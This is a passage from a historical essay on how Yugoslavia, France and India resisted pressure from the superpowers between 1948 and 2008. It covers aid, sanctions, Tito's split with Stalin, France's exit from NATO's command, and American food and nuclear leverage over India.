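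The boycott tightened over about a year, which gave Tito time to look for other trading partners. Britain did not have that time when it was losing dollars in November 1956. In six months Tito's government signed trade treaties with eight countries, including Britain, Switzerland, India and Argentina. It also revised its Five-Year Plan and raised military spending by half.

The danger of attack grew as the blockade failed. The New World Encyclopedia's *Tito-Stalin split* mentions thousands of border incidents. A draft of the CIA's *NIE-29*, an intelligence estimate from January 1951, judged that only an armed invasion, not a coup or pressure short of war, could remove Tito that year, and that Yugoslav forces could not resist a full Soviet invasion for long. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) found no new evidence on whether Moscow had decided to attack, but cautioned that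 the Soviet satellites had become better able to strike without warning.

American help started small. In July 1948 the United States released $60 million of Yugoslav gold but kept $17 million of Yugoslav deposits, mostly to compensate Americans whose property Yugoslavia had nationalised. In 1949 it relaxed export controls in return for an end to Yugoslav support for the Greek rebels. By the end of 1950 the United States had given or lent $121 million, Britain $48 million and France $4 million. Together these sums nearly equalled Yugoslavia's 1949 exports of $192 million. These figures come from the State Department's *Final Report of the Tripartite Official Conversations Concerning Economic Aid to Yugoslavia* (1951). In it, officials of the three countries proposed covering the next deficit with grants, with the United States paying 65 percent.

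The three-power programme delivered just over $600 million of aid, mostly food, before it closed at the end of 1955, according to Igrutinović's *The Scope and the Relevance of the US Economic and Military Aid*. In addition to this aid, the United States supplied weapons, including jet fighters and tanks. Time's *Yugoslavia the Cold Eye* later put all American aid since 1948 at more than $1.5 billion.

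Ordinary Yugoslavs bore much of the hardship that followed the break. The 1951 report found that the government was holding consumption at a dangerously low level to pay for arms and investment, and a drought in 1950 made the shortages worse. The country also remained a dictatorship after it escaped Soviet control. The regime jailed real and suspected supporters of Moscow, and its prison camp on the island of Goli Otok held about 13,000 people over the years.

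### Why Tito succeeded

Tito controlled the people who would have had to overthrow him. Jakovina and Previšić attribute the regime's survival to army officers and officials who had risen with the partisans and were loyal to him rather than to Moscow. Árbenz lost his army's support when its officers became afraid. Nagy inherited an officer corps full of Soviet agents, and Soviet tanks were already in Budapest. Yugoslavia had no Soviet garrison in 1948 that could have moved against Tito.

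Geography also helped Yugoslavia, which had ports on the Adriatic and land borders with Italy, Austria and Greece, so Western food and weapons could get in. Hungary had no coast, and its only neighbours outside the Soviet bloc were Yugoslavia and Austria. Soviet troops moved to seal the Austrian border on the first night of the rising. Guatemala had two coasts, but the American navy could watch both.

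Yugoslavia also had a rival patron willing to pay to support it. Western governments wanted to split the Communist bloc, and a Communist state that had survived outside the bloc was useful to them. Hungary received only sympathy and humanitarian supplies, because military help would have risked war with the Soviet army already in the country. Guatemala received one shipload of Czechoslovak arms, which it paid for itself.

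Aid gave Western donors leverage over Yugoslavia. They planned to supervise spending, demand economic data and make further help depend on the country's progress towards balancing its foreign payments. But the State Department also warned in its report against pressing Tito so hard that he might fall or lose his independence, the outcome the aid was meant to prevent. This gave Tito leverage of his own, which he used to refuse NATO membership and any commitment to fit his war plans to Western priorities. When he later recognised Communist East Germany, Washington announced a review of its aid but did not cut off deliveries already on the way.

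None of this would necessarily have stopped a Soviet invasion. American weapons arrived only in 1951, three years after the expulsion, and even then American analysts expected Yugoslavia to lose. Stalin could have attacked, and no record as direct as Malin's notes explains why he did not. He may have feared a wider war, particularly after the United States fought in Korea, or expected the blockade to succeed. Yugoslavia was still exposed to domination in those years by Pettit's definition, because its survival depended partly on Stalin's restraint.

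Stalin died in March 1953, and Khrushchev went to Belgrade in May 1955 to make peace. The two governments signed a declaration that normalised relations largely on Yugoslav terms. Tito had ended Yugoslavia's dependence on Soviet trade before Moscow lifted its blockade, so he could accept that trade again without giving up American wheat.

By 1956 the Soviet leaders were consulting Tito. On the night of 2 November Khrushchev flew to Tito's villa on the island of Brioni to win his support for invading Hungary. Khrushchev expected an argument, but Tito agreed that Soviet troops had to go in and helped choose Kádár to replace Nagy.

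## France's bomb and its withdrawal from NATO's command, 1958 to 2009

Unlike Yugoslavia, which left one superpower's sphere with help from the other, France loosened its ties to the United States without changing sides. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that French forces would leave NATO command and that foreign forces must leave France. The United States objected to both decisions, but it withdrew its forces within about a year and continued to protect France. By then France had nuclear weapons, which it had built against American wishes.

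### The treaty and the command

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and each gives the help it considers necessary. This commitment doesn't put any member's soldiers under foreign command.

The allies set up NATO's integrated command in the early 1950s. Member governments assign some of their forces to it in peacetime, and an international staff plans how those forces would fight. In a war, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer, would direct them. A government that leaves the command keeps the Article 5 promise of mutual defense but decides for itself when its troops fight and who leads them. It loses that promise only if it also leaves the treaty, which members have been able to do since 1969 with a year's notice.

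Vaïsse (2009), in *France and NATO*, explains that de Gaulle objected to NATO's integrated command because he thought it made France a subordinate, took responsibility away from its generals and might drag it into other countries' wars, such as Vietnam. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, American officials replied that they had found it "utterly impossible" to get European troops for Vietnam. That was a fair answer about troops, but American bases in France could still have made the country a target in a war it had not chosen.

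### From the 1958 proposal to the letter of 1966

De Gaulle returned to power in 1958, less than two years after France had learned from Suez to rely less on Washington. That year he asked Lauris Norstad, the American general who was then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, where the American nuclear weapons in France were and what their targets were. Norstad said he could answer only in private, but once their staffs had left the room, he said he could not answer at all. According to Prospect, de Gaulle told him that no French leader would hear such an answer again.

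In September 1958 de Gaulle sent a memorandum to Eisenhower and Macmillan. He wanted NATO to cover more of the world, its integrated system to be reformed, and France to share in directing Western strategy with the United States and Britain. Eisenhower and Macmillan stalled and reluctantly agreed to three-power talks, which settled nothing. France took its Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command in 1959 and its Atlantic naval forces in 1963. It also refused to let the United States keep missiles or stocks of nuclear weapons in France, so American fighter-bombers gradually left their French bases.

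France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and became the fourth country with nuclear weapons (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *French Nuclear Program*, 2017). In December 1962 the United States and Britain agreed to form a multilateral nuclear force and invited France to join. De Gaulle refused because he thought it would leave France's defence in American hands, and he doubted that the Americans would use their own bombs. A French force could deter the Soviet Union without matching its arsenal, by threatening more damage than conquering France was worth. French bombers could carry out such a threat from 1964.

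In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* of 7 March 1966, de Gaulle wrote that France would stay in the North Atlantic Treaty and fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression. But it would leave the integrated commands, stop placing forces at NATO's disposal and recover "the entire exercise of her sovereignty" over its territory.

The French government gave its reasons in a memorandum to the other fourteen members, reprinted in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*. It said that the Soviet threat had become less immediate, Europe's economies had recovered, and the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly. France was also acquiring atomic weapons, which by their nature it could not integrate into NATO's command. The government added that it would gladly have negotiated, but its partners all wanted to keep the existing system or strengthen it. Its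 view of its partners was reasonable after eight years of fruitless argument.

On 18 March 1966, the other fourteen NATO members declared that the integrated organisation was essential and that bilateral arrangements could not replace it. President Lyndon Johnson sent de Gaulle his full reply four days later. In the *Letter from US President Lyndon B. Johnson to General de Gaulle* (1966), he wrote that allied troops could hardly impair French sovereignty when France had invited them. He warned that relying on loosely coordinated national forces in a crisis had "proved disastrous in the past". But he ended by promising that "her place will await France whenever she decides to resume her leading role."

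### Moving out

On 29 March France proposed that American forces leave by 1 April 1967, though it said some complex problems might take longer. Washington replied that it could not accept the date, and France restated its position. But Johnson then told American forces to finish leaving by the end of March 1967, according to the GAO's *Movement Of American Forces From France (Operation FRELOC)* (1968), a report by Congress's auditors.

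The Americans had a legal case for staying longer. Four bilateral agreements covered their presence, and each ran for as long as the NATO treaty unless both sides agreed to end it sooner. One of them also let either side withdraw two years after asking for a revision. Washington offered to apply that two-year period to all the bases, but France refused. In May 1966 France stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about national defence. France got free partly by setting rules aside, although rules can also protect a weaker state, as Lovett argues.

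The Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975), the record of a hearing in January 1975, contains American officials' figures for the move. When it began, 32,000 American military personnel and civilian employees were in France with 38,000 dependants. They were spread over 186 installations and had about 820,000 tons of stores, worth $1.2 billion. More than 380,000 tons went to West Germany, more than 145,000 tons to Britain and about 90,000 tons back to the United States. The forces disposed of another 170,000 tons.

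The Army and Air Force met the deadline but lost track of weapons, ammunition and medical supplies during the move. A computer program error caused the Army to lose control of $107 million worth of stock. By the time of the audit, the Army had found $32 million of it and expected to need five years to find the rest. Part of the trouble was that French civilians had largely run the depots, and most chose not to follow the Americans to Germany. NATO had to move as well, and its main military headquarters went from the Paris area to Belgium.

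In January 1969 the United States asked France for $378 million, of which $276 million was for the remaining useful life of the bases and $102 million was for the cost of moving. France avoided serious discussion until October 1972, although American officials raised the claim at least 22 times. It then suggested paying 200 million francs, or about $43 million. The two governments settled on $100 million in December 1974, and the State Department expected France to pay over five years without interest. James Lowenstein, a State Department official, told senators that France had no established obligation to pay and that without a political deal the United States would have recovered nothing.

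The settlement France paid for leaving NATO's command was small for a country of its size. France spent far more on its nuclear force, but de Gaulle wanted that force whether or not France stayed in the command.

### Why Johnson held back

Several of Johnson's advisers wanted to punish France more harshly. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reports that Dean Acheson, George Ball and John McCloy thought the United States should withdraw its security guarantee from France. Acheson was a former secretary of state, Ball was the State Department's second-ranking official, and McCloy had been the American high commissioner in Germany.

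Officials also drafted a reply to de Gaulle meant to turn Western Europe, and perhaps the French, against him. John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, recalled in Prospect that Johnson took the draft away and changed its whole tone. Leddy remembered the result as "the sweetest reply", which is too generous. The letter of 22 March disputed de Gaulle's case at some length, though it contained no threat.

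The main dispute inside the Johnson administration was over roughly 76,000 French military personnel in West Germany. France was willing to leave them there if the Germans wanted them, but not under NATO's command. Ball and Acheson drafted instructions for McCloy, whom Johnson was sending to Bonn to discuss them. The draft, printed as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum*, barred McCloy from accepting any arrangement unless France promised to put the troops under NATO's commander in wartime and to plan with the allies in peacetime. Washington could also put pressure on France through the nuclear weapons it kept in Germany for the French forces to use, because the agreement covering those weapons applied only while the forces belonged to NATO.

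Schwartz's *NATO, Europe, and the Johnson Administration* argues that American officials designed the terms for keeping French troops in Germany so that France would reject them. Francis Bator, Johnson's adviser on Europe, objected. He warned that if the talks failed under American pressure and the French divisions left, the Germans would blame Washington for the damage to their relations with France. Johnson was on holiday at his ranch and did not read the warning for several days. By then McCloy had already delivered the tough message to the German foreign minister. Johnson then had the instructions changed so that Bonn could decide for itself, and the Germans let the troops stay on French terms. At a dinner party, Acheson accused Bator of making the greatest imperial power in history grovel to de Gaulle.

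Johnson feared that hitting back at France would seem to prove de Gaulle's point about American domination. In his *Memorandum from President Johnson to Secretary of State Rusk*, he wrote that he saw "no benefit to ourselves or to our allies" in debating France's position. He wanted to rebuild NATO without France. He told his aides that when a host asks you to leave, you don't argue, "you get your hat and go". *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Leddy)* records him telling a French visitor, Maurice Schumann, that he could do nothing about the decision except unite the other fourteen members.

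Johnson was not always so gracious. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled that Johnson insisted Rusk ask de Gaulle whether the American war cemeteries should leave France too. De Gaulle had no answer. In June the State Department told its embassies to avoid any impression of a campaign against France or de Gaulle, but also to show the "errors and dangers of Gaullist policies" (*Airgram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic and Consular Posts*).

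Johnson could have made France's withdrawal more painful by pressing the Germans to send the French troops home, or by keeping up a public quarrel that most Americans would have supported. France did depend on his restraint in both. The threat to withdraw the American guarantee was weaker than it sounds. American forces defending West Germany would have stood between the Soviet army and France whatever Washington had said about protecting the French, so the United States could not easily expose France without exposing its other allies.

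### Computers for the French bomb

Johnson was less lenient about the French nuclear programme. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) set out a policy of opposing any new nuclear force that was not assigned to NATO. Rusk explained in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that, under this policy, the United States would deny France anything that significantly helped an independent strategic force or made Americans look like major partners in one. In other matters it would treat France as a friend.

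Around the end of 1964, Rusk wrote about two cases. France had asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 defence agreement, and he urged approval. A refusal would have been only a minor technical inconvenience to the French, but they would have seen it as a broken promise. He was undecided about the other case, the sale of two computers.

Weapon designers use large computers to calculate how a warhead will behave, so that they need fewer test explosions. In the mid-1960s Washington refused to license American machines for the French Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, as it later refused India a supercomputer. In an exchange of letters with the French minister Michel Debré, the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975), Lodal and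 Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for the treaty argument, which left American policy as the only reason for the refusal.

France still tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1968. The refusal may have delayed the test, but it is hard to tell by how much, partly because France already had other American computers.

The refusals came soon after the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker, in 1964. Together these events persuaded de Gaulle's government to launch the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a French computer industry, in 1966. The government backed a new company, CII, and founded a research institute now called Inria.

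The company disappointed its sponsors. It relied heavily on public orders, and it built one of its first large machines under licence from an American design. Its partnership with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands broke up in 1975, when the French government chose to merge CII with a partly American-owned company. The research institute did better, and its engineers built Cyclades, an experimental network whose design influenced the internet.

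The plan did not free the weapons designers from American suppliers. By 1975 they had ordered a CDC 7600, a very powerful computer from the American firm Control Data. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had already told the French he would look kindly on the request. IBM protested because officials had told it that such sales were forbidden. In 1975 Kissinger also rejected his staff's proposal to seek the president's approval for one advanced computer.

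By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he recommended exempting the Control Data machine or a comparable American one from the ban. The French programme was now so advanced that a refusal might slow it but would not stop it. A refusal would also offend the French and risk reversing their growing military cooperation with the United States. The ban had lost much of its value to Washington, even though France still had no equivalent machine.

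### Cooperation on French terms

France kept its seat on NATO's political council and the mutual defence pledge. In August 1967 General Charles Ailleret, the head of the French armed forces, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's supreme commander, exchanged letters on how their forces would cooperate. French troops could fight alongside NATO's, but only on orders from Paris and under French command. A further agreement in July 1974 extended the planning from one French corps to the whole First Army.

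In June 1974 the allies recognised that the British and French nuclear forces contributed to NATO's deterrent. Under Kennedy, the American government had strongly criticised the French force.

The United States then secretly gave France technical help. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt describe programmes on missiles and nuclear safety that were under way in 1975, including talks about France's new M-4 missile and help in protecting its warheads from nuclear effects. The French wanted a cover story for the missile talks, but the Americans struggled to think of one.

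The Americans still decided how much to share. In November 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt told a French official that US law did not allow help with designing a booster trigger, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975). The Defense Department had also accepted samples of French warhead materials, and officials proposed exposing them to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada without telling France or sharing the results. Kissinger approved the plan, though he wrote "See me" beside it. This dependence was much milder than before, because France already had a working deterrent and could manage without American help.

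De Gaulle did not get the reform of NATO he had sought in 1958. Vaïsse argues that France's withdrawal from NATO's command strengthened American leadership. De Gaulle had wanted an immediate nuclear response to a Soviet attack. With France no longer there to object, the allies adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces first and keeping nuclear weapons as a last resort.

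### Independence at the allies' expense

American officials complained that France had kept the alliance's protection but left the work to others. They wrote in the paper published by the National Security Archive that de Gaulle had taken NATO apart knowing that "the US nuclear umbrella makes it safe for him to do so". Johnson had hinted at the same complaint in a short first reply on 7 March 1966, when he raised "grave questions" about how the alliance's responsibilities related to its benefits.

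The complaint is largely fair. West Germany lay between France and the Soviet bloc, so an invading army would have had to get through NATO's forces first. The allies lost airfields, supply lines and room to retreat. They also agreed to reimburse the United States up to $96 million for the move, in exchange for a little over a third of whatever France eventually paid.

France could reply that it had kept its pledge, paid for its own deterrent and left two divisions in Germany. But the Ball-Acheson draft rated those divisions as almost reserve forces and judged that, without common plans or American nuclear weapons, their military value would be negative, if anything. Ball and Acheson were arguing for a hard line, so they had reason to be harsh. The 1967 agreement partly met this criticism by giving the French and NATO commands a basis for planning together. The move also brought the United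 States some savings by letting it cut 18,000 military posts in Europe.

West Germany could not have followed France's example. It was on the front line and had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. If it had expelled NATO's forces, it would have lost its main defence, and France would have lost the protection those forces gave it. France's freedom therefore depended partly on its neighbours staying in the military command it had left.

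### The return in 2009

François Mitterrand voted to censure the government over the withdrawal in April 1966, but he kept France outside the command after he became president in 1981. His successor, Jacques Chirac, tried to rejoin it, and in December 1995 France returned to NATO's Military Committee, where the members' military chiefs meet. Chirac wanted French, Italian and Spanish officers to take turns leading the alliance's command in southern Europe. Washington refused, and in July 1997 France announced that it would stay out.

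By then French troops were serving in NATO operations in the Balkans, and they later served in Afghanistan. By 2008 France had about 1,700 troops in the NATO force in Kosovo and had agreed to raise its contingent in Afghanistan above 3,000. It was among NATO's five largest contributors of both money and troops, but it had little part in the staffs that planned the operations. President Nicolas Sarkozy gave this as a reason for returning to NATO's command: "We cannot risk the lives of our soldiers without taking part in the planning."

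Vaïsse adds that the end of the Cold War had made integration less binding, since members could now choose how far to take part in each operation. France also wanted a common European defence, and its European partners would accept one only if it was linked to NATO. Sarkozy announced in June 2008 that France would return to the command, and it did so at the alliance's summit in April 2009. It kept sole control of its nuclear weapons and stayed out of the Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy.

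## India under food aid pressure and nuclear sanctions, 1965 to 2008

In 1966, India had no nuclear weapons and needed American wheat to supply its cities, whereas France, which left NATO's command that year, had its own nuclear weapons and could feed itself. Over the next four decades, American governments held back wheat, reactor fuel, a computer and loans to change what India did. India devalued its currency under this pressure, but it learned to feed itself and built nuclear weapons. In 2008 it won an exemption from nuclear trade rules that other countries had written in response to its first nuclear test.

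### Wheat by the month

From the 1950s the United States sold India surplus wheat under Public Law 480, which let India pay partly in rupees. The sales cleared American grain stocks and let India save its dollars for machinery. American wheat equalled at most about 15 percent of India's own grain output. But by the mid-1960s the public grain distribution system in the cities relied on it almost completely, according to *Ideas, Interests and Institutions in Policy Change* (Varshney 1988).

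The rains then failed, and India's harvest fell from a record 88 million tons to 72 million in 1965–66, according to Johnson's *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India* (1967). American wheat stocks had also shrunk by two-fifths since 1961, but no other country could sell India so much grain so cheaply.

In the autumn of 1965 President Lyndon Johnson took personal charge of food aid shipments to India and began approving them for only a month or so at a time, which became known as the short tether. He wanted India to pay its farmers more, irrigate more land and let private companies make more fertiliser. That November his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, met India's food minister, C. Subramaniam, in Rome and signed a three-page agreement on such reforms. Lester Brown, the American official who drafted it, recalls in The Globalist's *U.S.-India* (2014) that ships stopped sailing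 several times because India had fallen behind on its promises.

Johnson also resented India's criticism of his war in Vietnam. In a February 1966 call transcribed in the Miller Center's *No “One-Way Deal”* (1966), he told Freeman that he was waiting to see what kind of foreign policy he could have with India. In November he complained that Indira Gandhi, prime minister since January, would call Tito or somebody else and "just give us hell". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his calls that month shows that he also worried about a tight budget, low grain stocks and voters who had just punished his party for "give-away days".

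By then India was in a second year of drought. In late August the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, had recommended another 2 million tons. In October Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, warned Johnson that Gandhi's opponents were accusing her of selling India's dignity. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1966) ends with two options, and Johnson ticked "I still think we ought to hold off". On 8 November Bowles wrote in his *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1966) that even immediate approval would leave a gap in arrivals by mid-January, when food would be shortest. He added that the policy had made rational long-term planning in India impossible.

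Johnson released 900,000 tons in December and 2 million more in February 1967, and offered up to another 3 million if other countries matched it. He later wrote that he had never meant anyone to starve, and American wheat shipments to India peaked in 1966, at about 10 million tons. India was under pressure because it did not know whether the next month's ships would sail. It received most of the grain it needed, but only as long as Johnson kept permitting it, which is very close to what Pettit means by domination.

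### What India conceded

India's clearest concession was devaluing its currency. The United States suspended aid when India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, then made resuming it conditional on wider economic reforms, including a devaluation that the World Bank also wanted. India's finance and commerce ministries had both rejected the idea, but Gandhi's government devalued the rupee by 36.5 percent in June 1966. The decision hurt her party in the 1967 elections.

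Johnson also claimed credit for India's new farm policy, but India had begun work on it before he applied pressure. Subramaniam had proposed higher prices for farmers in June 1964, and by January 1965 India had set up one body to advise on those prices and another to buy and store grain. Varshney therefore concludes that India's leaders were already moving in the direction Johnson pushed them.

Foreign pressure may still have helped Subramaniam against his opponents at home. The finance minister, T. T. Krishnamachari, refused to devalue the rupee or to spend scarce foreign currency on fertiliser. He resigned over a corruption allegation at the end of 1965, when the prime minister needed someone who would accept devaluation. His successor released the money for fertiliser.

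Johnson failed to silence India on Vietnam, and after 1967 he had less leverage. Plant breeders in Mexico, supported by the American Rockefeller Foundation, had developed short-stemmed wheat that yielded far more grain when given enough water and fertiliser. India imported 18,000 tons of seed for the 1966–67 season. Farmers planted high-yielding varieties on 1.9 million hectares that year and on 15.4 million by 1970–71. With better rains, the total grain harvest reached 95 million tons in 1967–68 and 108 million three years later.

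In 1968, with surpluses growing and farm prices falling, American officials reversed their position and asked India to take more wheat than it had requested. India ended its Public Law 480 imports on 31 December 1971. After poor harvests in the mid-1970s, it bought about 800,000 tons of American wheat, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 62875 From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. The United States made the sale even though India had recently exploded a nuclear device.

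### The 1974 test and the fuel for Tarapur

India set off that device underground in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada. The United States had supplied the heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* explains that India had promised both countries to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but that international inspectors had no access to it.

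Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976, so Indian engineers had to finish a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan alone. The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common rules on what they would sell and to whom. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, also lists American laws from the same years. One of them, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, gave countries that bought American fuel two years to open all their peaceful nuclear facilities to international inspection.

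This law clashed with a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, until 1993. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection and insisted that the United States supply the promised fuel. When President Jimmy Carter approved a shipment of 38 tons of uranium in 1980, the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block it. Carter telephoned half a dozen senators, ThePrint reports. The Senate narrowly voted to allow the shipment, which went ahead because both chambers had to agree to stop it.

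Carter's officials had meanwhile been looking for another supplier of fuel for Tarapur. They wanted one that was neither American nor Soviet, and by late 1979 they had settled on France, according to the conference paper *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*. France took over the deliveries in the early 1980s, so India got its substitute supplier with Washington's help. A complete cut-off would have been awkward for the Americans because India could have argued that it was then free to extract plutonium from Tarapur's used fuel.

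India's refusal hurt it in other ways. In the early 1980s, a finished reactor near Madras sat idle for two years because India lacked heavy water. India could have imported some, but only if it promised to use the reactor solely for peaceful purposes.

Indian scientists also wanted more tests, because the 1974 explosion had not given them a reliable weapon. Indira Gandhi approved one in 1982 or 1983 but changed her mind within 24 hours. Some analysts cited by Fair think she feared American retaliation when India depended on foreign aid and IMF loans, although nobody who took part has publicly explained her decision.

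### A supercomputer refused

In the late 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer. American officials feared that weapons and missile designers would use it, the same fear that had led the United States to deny computers to France. They instead let India buy a less powerful Cray for forecasting the monsoon.

In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputer. The centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers could not make or buy a single very fast processor, so they linked many cheaper ones that worked on parts of a calculation at the same time. Parallel computing suits problems that divide easily, such as weather models, but programmers have to rewrite their software for it. The processors were a British design, so India had replaced the American machine but still depended on foreign chips.

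### Five tests and an automatic penalty

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had long promised to develop nuclear weapons, had taken office in March at the head of a weak coalition. Fair argues that Indian officials also thought testing would do the country less harm in 1998 than later. They expected a worldwide test ban to take effect and sanctions to hurt more as India's economy opened to foreign trade and investment.

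India's leaders could read the American penalties in advance. The 1994 version of the Glenn Amendment applied to any country that exploded a nuclear device and had not done so before 1967. The president had to end all aid except food and humanitarian help, stop arms sales and military financing, and refuse government credit and guarantees. He also had to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, bar American banks from lending to the offending government, and block exports of certain technology. He could delay the sanctions for up to 30 days but could not waive them himself, and the law contained no procedure for ending them, as Grimmett (1999) points out in *Nuclear Sanctions*.

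Congress intended that rigidity. A former aide to Senator John Glenn explained that Congress gave President Ronald Reagan no waiver when it approved an early version of the Glenn Amendment in 1981, because it expected him to excuse a Pakistani test for the sake of the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan. In Lovett's terms, the amendment was less arbitrary than the short tether, because India knew the rule and could decide whether a test was worth the penalty.

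President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. India lost $51 million in American aid, a tiny sum compared with its budget. The larger direct loss was in credit, as the US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, stopped supporting about $500 million of pending sales to India.

Fourteen countries suspended their own aid, according to *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999). Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in loans to India. Germany withheld $168 million, Sweden $119 million and Australia $2.6 million. Britain, France and Russia imposed no comparable sanctions, and in June Russia signed an agreement to build two power reactors in southern India. But all three joined the rest of the G-8, a group of large economies, in opposing new international loans except for basic needs such as health and schooling. Their support mattered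 because the United States had less than 18 percent of the votes at the World Bank and the IMF. The coalition postponed $1.17 billion in lending to India.

### What the sanctions cost India

To gauge the effect of sanctions, Morrow and Carriere looked at money flowing into India rather than total output, because sanctions affect investment first and output only later. Net inflows from April to June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, a fall equal to about 1 percent of GDP.

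This figure does not measure the cost of the sanctions, because investors were also leaving emerging markets after the Asian financial crisis, feared a war with Pakistan, and disliked India's June budget. Aid payments, the flow foreign governments controlled most directly, barely changed. This was because the sanctions stopped new loans but not payments on World Bank project loans India had already signed, which were spread over four to eight years.

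To judge how much the sanctions mattered to private investors, Morrow and Carriere compared Bombay share prices with an index of other Asian markets on days with sanctions news. Indian shares fell 6 percent against the index in the three days after the first tests, and almost 10 percent just after Washington published the details of the sanctions on 18 June. They rose about 12 percent against it when the Senate voted to exempt farm credit. But from the tests to the end of the year, Indian shares lost 27 percent while the rest of Asia lost 4 percent, and they did not recover when Clinton lifted most of the sanctions. Morrow and Carriere therefore blame Indian economic policy for most of the fall and call the effect of the sanctions marginal but not negligible. Their method gives good evidence that investors cared about sanctions, but it cannot measure the effect in dollars.

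India roughly made up the drop in inflows that summer by selling Resurgent India Bonds to Indians living abroad, which raised more than $4 billion. The sanctions also delayed some projects, including India's new light combat aircraft, which relied on American engines and flight controls and did not make its first flight until January 2001.

### The same law in Pakistan

Pakistan answered with its own tests on 28 and 30 May and came under the same sanctions. It had little American aid left to lose, because Washington had cut off most aid in 1990 over the nuclear programme. It was vulnerable because it needed cash quickly, as Britain had in 1956. The table uses figures from Morrow and Carriere and from Grimmett.

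| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves, April 1998 | $26 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Foreign reserves, autumn 1998 | Above April's level | $458 million |
| International lending at stake | $1.17 billion in new loans | $1.2 billion still due from an IMF credit |
| Money from citizens abroad | Over $4 billion from bonds | Remittances stopped |

Pakistan was counting on the IMF money to cover its foreign payments in 1998. When investors realised that the G-8 would block it, new private money almost stopped coming in. On the open market, the rupee fell from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July, and the government later cut its growth forecast from 6 percent to 3.1 percent. Arab lenders had discussed a $1.5 billion rescue but waited for Pakistan to settle with the IMF. The government made things worse by freezing foreign currency accounts on the day of its first tests.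 The freeze frightened off the Pakistanis abroad who had been sending money home.

Pakistan still kept its bomb, and its poverty gave it some protection from sanctions. Senator Richard Lugar warned that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interest. By late July, American officials had said they would let the IMF negotiate a loan with Pakistan and abstain when the IMF's board voted on it.

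### Lifting the sanctions

American farmers got the first exemption from the sanctions. Pakistan, the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, was about to hold an auction in mid-July that American sellers could not enter without government credit. Senator Mitch McConnell said that stopping the sales would make no difference to dinner tables in Islamabad, "but it sure will in Topeka". The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credit, and Clinton signed the law on 14 July, the day before the auction closed.

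Congress went further in October 1998 and let Clinton waive most of the economic sanctions on both countries for a year. He announced the waivers in November, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing. In October 1999 Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to the military sanctions. Both chambers passed that law within two days of a military coup in Pakistan and barely debated the coup.

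Farm exports explain only part of this retreat. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* also points to American companies that wanted Indian customers and to a prosperous Indian-American community of about 1.2 million people. By mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House belonged to a caucus that promoted ties with India.

The technology controls lasted longer. In November 1998 the Commerce Department listed more than 200 organisations, most of them Indian, that could receive a wide range of American goods only under licence. It removed 51 in March 2000, just before Clinton visited India. Frontline's *Piecemeal waivers* (2000) dismissed such concessions as "baby carrots" and reported that about $70 million of American development aid was still unspent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted help from India and Pakistan, and George W. Bush waived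 the remaining sanctions that month.

India had meanwhile declared a halt to testing but had not signed the test ban treaty, one of Washington's main demands. Morrow and Carriere do not treat this as proof that sanctions fail, because Washington eased them too quickly to give a good test. Many loans were paid out over several years, so India would have felt most of the loss of new lending only later. The threat of sanctions may also have delayed the tests by years, a delay left out of any study of sanctions that starts in May 1998. R. Venkataraman, who was defence minister in 1983, said that international pressure had stopped tests that year and again in 1995.

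Still, the speed of the retreat is itself evidence that the law was not firm. Morrow and Carriere wanted Congress to keep the penalties automatic so that other governments would believe in them. But the penalties would stay automatic only as long as Congress chose not to amend the law, and American exporters had begun to lose sales within weeks.

### The nuclear exemption

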